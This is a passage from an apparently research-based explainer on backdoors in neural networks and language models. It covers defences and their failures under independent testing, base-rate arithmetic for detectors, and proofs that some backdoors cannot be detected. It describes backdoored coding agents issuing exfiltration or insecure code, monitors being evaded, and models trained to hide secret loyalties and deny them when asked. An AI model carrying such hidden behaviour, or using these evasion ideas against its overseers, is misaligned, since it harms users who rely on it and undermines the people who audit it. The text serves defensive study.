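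The monitor's perfect detection rate was measured on one payload, repeated in different conversations. The destination folder's name contained "exfil", short for exfiltration, or data theft. An attacker would choose a name that looks like the company's own backup folder, and the monitor might then do worse.

A user can also watch an agent's commands before using it for real work. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored agents issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while an agent trained on the same clean data never did. The researchers recognised the command because they knew its text. A user would need something like the monitor to spot it, and a false-positive rate of 1.73% is nearly as high as the rate at which the malicious command appears.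 The user would therefore have to read the flagged commands and look for one that recurs.

### Payloads that these limits do not stop

These measures all restrict a model's actions. If the payload is an answer, there is no forbidden file or network address to block. A model that disparages one politician, recommends one company's products or calls a harmful message safe does its damage when somebody believes it. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes manipulated output and leaves users to deal with it.

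Insecure code is harder to guard against, because writing code is a coding agent's job and it needs no extra permission to leave out a check on a web form. The code runs without trouble in the isolated environment, the log records an ordinary edit, and a hurried reviewer approves it. The harm comes months later, when an attacker uses the flaw in the finished product. The user has to catch it by reviewing and testing the code, as they would for code from a contractor they don't know. A probe might show which code to review first, since Anthropic's probe picked out the requests that its test model was about to answer with insecure code.

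## Do the reported success rates hold outside the original tests?

Most of the reported success rates come from the researchers who proposed each defence. They also chose the attacks, the data and the settings, and a user's case may differ in all three. Other researchers have since tested many defences under the same conditions, and a good number did worse than in their original tests.

### What the original tests left out

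*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% were tested on ImageNet. The most common test attacks were BadNets and the faint-overlay attack of Chen and colleagues, both from 2017.

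Few papers tried clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. About 42% of the papers did not consider an adaptive attacker, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, although most of the models a user checks are probably clean.

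### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves against five attacks on four network designs. They used the handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows what three of the defences did to models that had no backdoor. I-BAU, the repair described earlier, trains the model against the worst change to the input. NAD trains a model to imitate the attention patterns of a cleaner copy. Metasift picks out a clean subset of the training data before training starts.

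| Average accuracy of clean models | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 69% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

On the digits, NAD kept accuracy above 90% and cut the attack success rate to between 10% and 18%. On ImageNet, the models it repaired did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. I-BAU reduced the attack success rate on ImageNet to below 5%, but only because the repaired models had lost the ability to recognise almost anything, including the trigger. Many papers leave out clean accuracy, and by attack success rate alone this result would count as a success.

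Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it needs the training data, which the user doesn't have. It also ruined the models on CIFAR-100. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

These tests used the default settings in each defence's published code, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have helped. A user would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and could adjust the settings until it recovered, but without the trigger they couldn't tell whether the backdoor was working again too.

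### Why a defence stops one attack and misses another

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 12 defences against 14 attacks, and every defence failed against at least one. They explain the pattern with two properties of a backdoor, orthogonality and linearity.

Orthogonality measures how separate the backdoor is from the ordinary task. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each weight. The researchers compute one gradient from clean examples, *g*_c, and one from triggered examples, *g*_b, and take the angle between them:

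angle = arccos( *g*_b · *g*_c / (‖*g*_b‖ ‖*g*_c‖) ).

Suppose a model has two weights and the clean gradient is (1, 0), so the ordinary task depends only on the first weight. If the backdoor's gradient is (0.2, 1), the angle between the two gradients is 79°. The backdoor then depends mostly on the second weight, and pruning that weight would disable it with little damage to the ordinary task. If the backdoor's gradient is (1, 1), the angle is 45°, and the user can't remove all of the backdoor without damaging the ordinary task.

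A large angle also helps the attacker in one way. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of a network, that clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged if the backdoor's gradient is at right angles to the change this training makes in the weights.

Linearity measures how simply the backdoor works inside the network. The researchers find the neurons most responsible for the backdoor, add small random changes to their inputs, and check how well a straight line predicts the resulting changes in their outputs. A score of 1 is a perfect fit. When linearity is high, a flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from clean ones, which should help methods that reconstruct triggers, separate activations or classify weights.

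The table shows six of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly index is above 2.

| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Neural Cleanse index | Attack success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 79° | 0.99 | 7.77 | 1.5% |
| Faint overlay | 73° | 1.00 | 5.67 | 5.9% |
| Invisible noise made for each image (LIRA) | 73° | 1.00 | 2.85 | 60.4% |
| Slight warping | 65° | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.9% |
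| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 1.80 | 99.9% |
| Two ordinary objects together | 43° | 0.68 | 1.61 | 91.3% |

The theory fits the top and bottom of the table well but is less reliable in between. LIRA scores as high as the faint overlay on both properties, yet it still worked 60% of the time after fine-pruning. The warping trigger has a smaller angle, and fine-pruning almost eliminated it. The dataset also affects detection. On German road signs, Neural Cleanse caught the last two attacks but missed the faint overlay, which it had easily found on CIFAR-10.

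An attacker can reduce the angle deliberately. When the researchers made a patch work on only one class of image, the angle fell to about 50°. After fine-pruning, the attack still succeeded 50% of the time for one pair of classes and 7% to 9% of the time for two other pairs, compared with about 1% for an ordinary patch. Measuring the angle requires triggered inputs, so the user can't use it to find out which kind of backdoor they face.

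### Language models

Something similar happens in language models. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They planted backdoors using both clean-label poisoning and the more common dirty-label kind, in which the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the correct answer. Without a defence, most of the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

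| Defence | Average attack success, dirty-label | Average attack success, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CROW | 15.6% | about 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

To find the reason, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to examine the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. In the dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of these features became active mainly when a backdoored model processed its trigger. In the clean-label ones, only 10 to 16 did, and more of the others were also used in ordinary processing. Holding the suspicious features at normal values weakened most backdoors of both kinds. But the researchers identified those features using a clean model and triggered inputs, so a user couldn't repeat the procedure.

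The backdoor's location in the model also matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two removal methods on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. The methods don't require knowing the trigger, but neither reliably removed the backdoor.

Benchmarks for language models also measure different things. ToxScreen scores a defender on recovering the trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test whether an auditor can discover a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with a set of tools. Models that learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, so a success rate measured on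 one kind would poorly predict the rate on the other.

### Compressed models

Many users save memory by running a quantised copy of a model. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values, 256 for 8-bit numbers. If the largest weight is 1.27, the values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12.

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted a BadNets patch in two classifiers, compressed them and ran five defences. Only Neural Cleanse detected anything.

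| Weights | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: detected? | Road signs: attack success | Road signs: detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (original) | 99.8% | Yes | 99.4% | Yes |
| 8-bit | 99.8% | No | 99.4% | No |
| 4-bit | 91.0% | No | 99.3% | Yes |

In the original CIFAR-10 model, the mask for the attacker's label had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit version, the mask size for every label was 27.9. Pandey and Ye explain that rounding turns the model's smooth response into steps, so the search can't identify which small changes would help. The identical sizes for all ten labels suggest that the search got almost no information from the model.

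The evidence comes from only one defence and one kind of attack. The other four defences failed even on the uncompressed models. In the tests, each defence received only clean images, but three of those four (activation clustering, spectral signatures and STRIP) work by finding triggered inputs among clean ones.

Pandey and Ye advise scanning a model before compressing it, but a user who downloads only the compressed copy can't do that. Scanning the original may not be enough, because in some earlier attacks they cite, the backdoor stays inactive until someone compresses the model. A user who has both versions should check both.

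### What a flag is worth

Even with an accurate success rate, a user can't tell how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored without knowing how common backdoored models are. The detector of edited language models described earlier caught 91.4% of them and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models. If a user ran it on 10,000 models, 100 of which were backdoored, and these rates held, it would flag about 91 backdoored models and 960 clean ones. Only about 9% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

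| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 960 | 8,940 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,051 | 8,949 | 10,000 |

Only 91 of the 1,051 flags are right, or about 9%. Of the models that pass, about 0.1% are backdoored. If π is the share of backdoored models, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*),

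share of passed models with a backdoor = π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

| Backdoored models in the collection | Flags that are right | Passed models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 8.7% |

A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by *d*/*f*, about 9.4 here, and a pass divides them by about 10.5, whatever the starting share of backdoored models. The detector is therefore more useful for choosing which models to investigate than for deciding which to reject. A second detector's flag could add evidence, but it would add less if the same harmless oddities mislead both detectors.

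The true false-positive rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 26%. If one model in 100 is backdoored, about 32% of flagged models would be backdoored at the lower rate and about 3% at the higher.

### How common are backdoored models?

Nobody knows what share of models in public collections are backdoored. The most direct evidence comes from *CLIBE* (2024), which introduces a detector that slightly changes a text classifier's weights to favour one label, then checks how strongly the change affects other texts. The detector scanned 49 models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and flagged three.

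Two of the three models made few mistakes when the researchers tested them with likely triggers. The third, a toxic-comment detector, misclassified 96% of texts containing one type of trigger. It had more than 190,000 downloads in a month. The researchers suspect a planted backdoor but haven't confirmed it.

One in 49 is about 2%, and if that share of models were backdoored, about 16% of the flags in the calculation above would be right. But a sample this small is consistent with a share anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, so the proportion of correct flags could be anywhere from 0.5% to 54%. The sample also left out the many models that few people download. Clean models alone might produce three flags, since the detector wrongly flagged up to 7.5% of clean models in the researchers' own tests, and at that rate it would flag three or four out of 49.

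A clean result from Hugging Face's security scans doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the scans check for known malware, unsafe loading code and suspicious files. They raised no warning about a model that the researchers had backdoored through its chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model. The scans would also miss a backdoor in the weights, because it involves no malicious file.

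The answer also depends on what counts as a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face after running them through a compiler, a program that converts a model to run faster on particular hardware. The researchers reconstructed working triggers for 31 of the models without having altered any of them. Like the natural backdoors described earlier, these triggers reveal weaknesses but are not evidence of tampering.

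There is also little evidence of real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed evidence up to August 2026 on dormant backdoors that could turn many agents destructive at once. It found no public case of the whole sequence, and it warns against using laboratory demonstrations to estimate how common such attacks are.

### What a defence paper would have to report

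A user would first need a scanner's false-positive rate and the number of clean models used to measure it. Tanveer's scanner labelled none of 17 clean models "backdoored", which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 16%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The test models should include ordinary fine-tuned and compressed models, since people download these.

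A paper that tests a defence should report detection rates separately for each type of trigger, payload and planting method, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. If the defence repairs the model, the paper should also report clean accuracy, attack success and the effect on models with no backdoor. Abad and colleagues also ask for running times, repeated runs with a measure of their variation, and equal tuning for every defence compared.

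Researchers should choose a detector's cut-off as a user would, without triggered inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for a detector that checks prompts. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 5% of 50 clean prompts. Across eight settings with clean models, the detector then flagged an average of between 5.2% and 7.6% of 50 new prompts. The researchers also trained backdoors to suppress the signal the detector uses, and found that the backdoors disappeared along with the signal.

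An adaptive attacker can also run a published detector on each version of a backdoored model and upload only one that passes. If the attacker can find such versions, the detector catches none of the models that attacker uploads, however high its detection rate was in the paper.

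## Is there proof that some backdoors cannot be found?

All the detectors described so far miss some backdoors, but this doesn't show that a better detector would miss them too. Theorists have proved that there are some backdoors that no detector can find in a reasonable time. Each proof makes assumptions about what the user can see and what the attacker controls, and most also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

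### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor built from digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a second component, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, this component overrides the classifier's answer. The company can then charge applicants for small changes to their details that create a valid signature.

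If a signature has 256 bits and each message has only one valid signature, a random guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right, and no efficient method does much better against a secure scheme. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient program that only queries the model can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

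Seeing past attacks doesn't help the user either, because a valid signature works only for its own message. Someone who has seen many triggered applications still can't produce a new one, whereas anyone can copy a BadNets patch from one stamped image.

A user can't reconstruct a triggered input from the weights, because the model contains only the public key. The user might still detect the backdoor by noticing the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make no attempt to hide.

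Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can modify any network so that its answers stay the same but ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change its weights. However, a user who tried to teach such a network a new task would notice that it learned nothing.

Finding a trigger can take many queries even without cryptography. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, consider a user who has unlimited computing time and a complete list of the possible backdoored models. The user wants any trigger that works, but sees only the label the model returns for each query. Wrong labels can quickly narrow down the list in one family of models, while in another a wrong label may rule out only one model. The two families are otherwise matched: each candidate trigger has the same attack success rate in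 both, and each query returns every label equally often across the family.

| Possible models | Queries needed, informative labels | Queries needed, uninformative labels | Queries needed if the user learns only whether the target label appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

These are worst-case figures, and the last row comes from the paper's formulas. For the three smaller sizes, Hwang and Seok trained image classifiers that matched the predictions. A real user has no complete list of possible models, but a user with the weights can use more information than labels alone.

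### When the user can read every weight

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a separate result for users who can see the weights, but it covers only a restricted kind of model. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer, which computes

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)) ).

The trainer chooses the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights *w*ᵢ.

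The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure but draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that hides a secret vector. Adding this vector to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, or nearly so. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 and the cosines are 0.8 and −0.3. The weighted sum is 1.3, so the answer is positive. Adding the secret vector changes the cosines to −0.8 and 0.3, so the sum becomes −1.3 and the answer is negative.

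They prove that distinguishing these *g*ᵢ from honestly drawn random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption on the same problems. If these problems are hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. A client could check every step of the training and still miss it, unless they also checked that the random numbers were drawn honestly.

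The result has little direct bearing on most downloaded models, because ordinary training adjusts every layer. The trigger is also easy to steal, since anyone who sees an input with and without it can subtract one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work even better. So the backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage over anyone else who has the model.

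Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and fixed, with fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Backdoored and honestly trained models then have almost the same probability distribution, so no one can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

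With their backdoor, however, adding the secret vector changes an input greatly but barely changes the model's output. An attacker could use it to disguise an input that the model should treat differently, but not to choose any payload they like. Models of this kind that nobody has tampered with also give nearly the same output for some pairs of very different inputs, so finding such a pair would not prove tampering.

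*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers image classifiers closer to the ones people download, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It compares a backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Under stated conditions, the noise doesn't change the copy's answers. The paper proves that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the noisy copy, assuming that sparse PCA, a standard statistical problem, is hard.

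A user with the original weights could see that somebody had changed them, but not whether the change was only noise. The user could reject every model with unexplained noise, but would then reject harmless ones too. In tests, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did only slightly better than guessing. The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a user with the original model could measure.

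Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Kalavasis and colleagues for backdooring language models, which relies on program obfuscation. The method is far too inefficient to use, and its proof requires even the models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated programs. Draguns and colleagues also built cryptographic backdoors into transformer language models in 2024, as Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

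### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A user who can't find a backdoor in advance may still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which every function answers yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
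2. A trigger *x** is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function *f**. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x**, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger, and must decide which.

A class of functions is "defendable" for a given ε if one method wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

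Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can win almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, but not otherwise. Here *d* is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains, for each possible list of yes-or-no answers, a function that matches it. Learning theorists also use *d* to measure how many examples it takes to learn a function.

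In the winning method, the defender uses the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, predicts the answer on the new input from these labelled examples, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

Suppose *d* is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000. Each sample contains about 20,000 inputs and has at most a 20% chance of including an input whose answer the backdoor changes. With enough repetitions, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. If the backdoor changes one answer in 100, each sample can contain only about 20 inputs if that chance is to stay at or below 20%, and the proof then guarantees nothing better than guessing.

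A rare trigger is therefore harder to find by testing but easier to recognise when it arrives, because the function's other answers are better evidence of what the answer would be without the backdoor. This is of little use for a large neural network, because the network's VC dimension is so large that the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers, and the exact method takes exponential time.

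With a realistic limit on time, any class that a program can efficiently learn from examples is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, so defence can be easier than learning. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a natural example of a class where defence is faster. If inputs are uniformly random, a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints needs more than 30 questions for fewer than one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually requires a long series of questions like this, so the defender can reject any input that leads to one.

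Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all reasonably small logic circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. The defender then can't recognise the trigger, even when given the whole circuit and the triggered input.

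### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The approach builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for most inputs, but an attacker has corrupted its answer to 7 + 8. The user picks a random number, such as 35, and asks for 7 + 35 and 8 − 35. The program returns 42 and −27. The user then asks for 42 + (−27) and gets 15 without asking for 7 + 8. To correct occasional errors, the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

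A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function. Suppose the right answer is 2*x* + 1, but the model outputs 50 when *x* is 3. The user queries it at 1 and 2, gets 3 and 5, and extends the line to get 7. When inputs have more dimensions, the user draws two random points on a line through the input of interest and predicts its output from theirs, then repeats this and takes the median prediction. Each point on its own is an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't corrupt many such points without lowering the model's accuracy.

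| What the correct answers look like | What the user gets | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | A corrected answer for one input | Queries, whose number doesn't grow with the input's dimension |
| Nearly polynomial | A corrected answer for one input | More queries for higher-degree polynomials |
| Nearly "Fourier-heavy" | A whole clean model | Queries and fresh labelled examples |

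A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of products of inputs that are each +1 or −1, in which no non-zero coefficient is very small. Shallow decision trees are one example. An accurate model must contain roughly the same large coefficients as the true function, whatever else the attacker did. The user queries the model to find which products have large coefficients, then builds a new model by estimating those coefficients from trusted data. The attacker's choices therefore have almost no effect on the new model.

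This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems that a user can't determine whether a model has a backdoor, because the method works without determining that. It relies on an assumption about the task and needs only a model that is accurate on average.

The theorems are severely limited by their assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed, which photographs and sentences are not. Errors can also grow, so the basic linear method needs the model's ordinary errors to be about 20*n* times smaller than the error the user will accept, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, repairing a model through queries is no easier than learning the task from scratch. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

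### Do ordinary backdoors behave like the ones in the proofs?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, so anyone who uses a model from an untrusted source must accept the risk. Choudhary and colleagues argue that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without detecting them. On this view, a better scanner only leads attackers to build backdoors it misses, and the proofs show that they can always do so.

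In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion without using cryptography. They prove that no detector can work against every possible attack unless the data is very simple. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, their formula requires a training set so large that the number of examples has about 3,700 digits. The result holds even if the defender has the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data.

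This is because an attacker can poison the data just by secretly selecting which clean examples to include. Each example looks ordinary, and the selection becomes detectable only when examples start to repeat. But under the definition, this is a backdoor whether or not the trained model has a working trigger and payload. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios if it relies on an assumption about the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about natural features also implies that detection needs such an assumption.

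The opposing view is that backdoors produced by ordinary training leave traces, because training has to be able to learn them. Kaneko proves a version of this for poisoning in which the attacker's secret rule affects training only through the labels. Training on those labels produces a model that recognises the trigger, so a defender with as many correctly labelled examples could train a recogniser the same way. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's training to learn.

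Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, and a user who has never seen an attack has none. The theorem shows that cryptography can't protect this kind of backdoor, but not that a user can find it. Searches failed on the *ToxScreen* models even though no cryptography protected their backdoors. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret, tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights.

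Other theorists also distinguish their constructions from ordinary training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning can probably be detected, because methods like spectral signatures have succeeded. Christiano and colleagues think training alone is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but they find it more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also note that someone with access to the whole training process may have enough information to detect the trigger despite the obfuscation.

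The impossibility results therefore matter more when the supplier might have planted the backdoor than when only an outsider could have. An outsider who can only publish poisoned text has to rely on what ordinary training will learn, and a scan has some chance of finding the backdoor. A supplier who controls the training or the weights can use constructions designed to defeat scanners, so a clean scan is weaker evidence that the supplier's model has no backdoor, even if the scanner did well on poisoned models.
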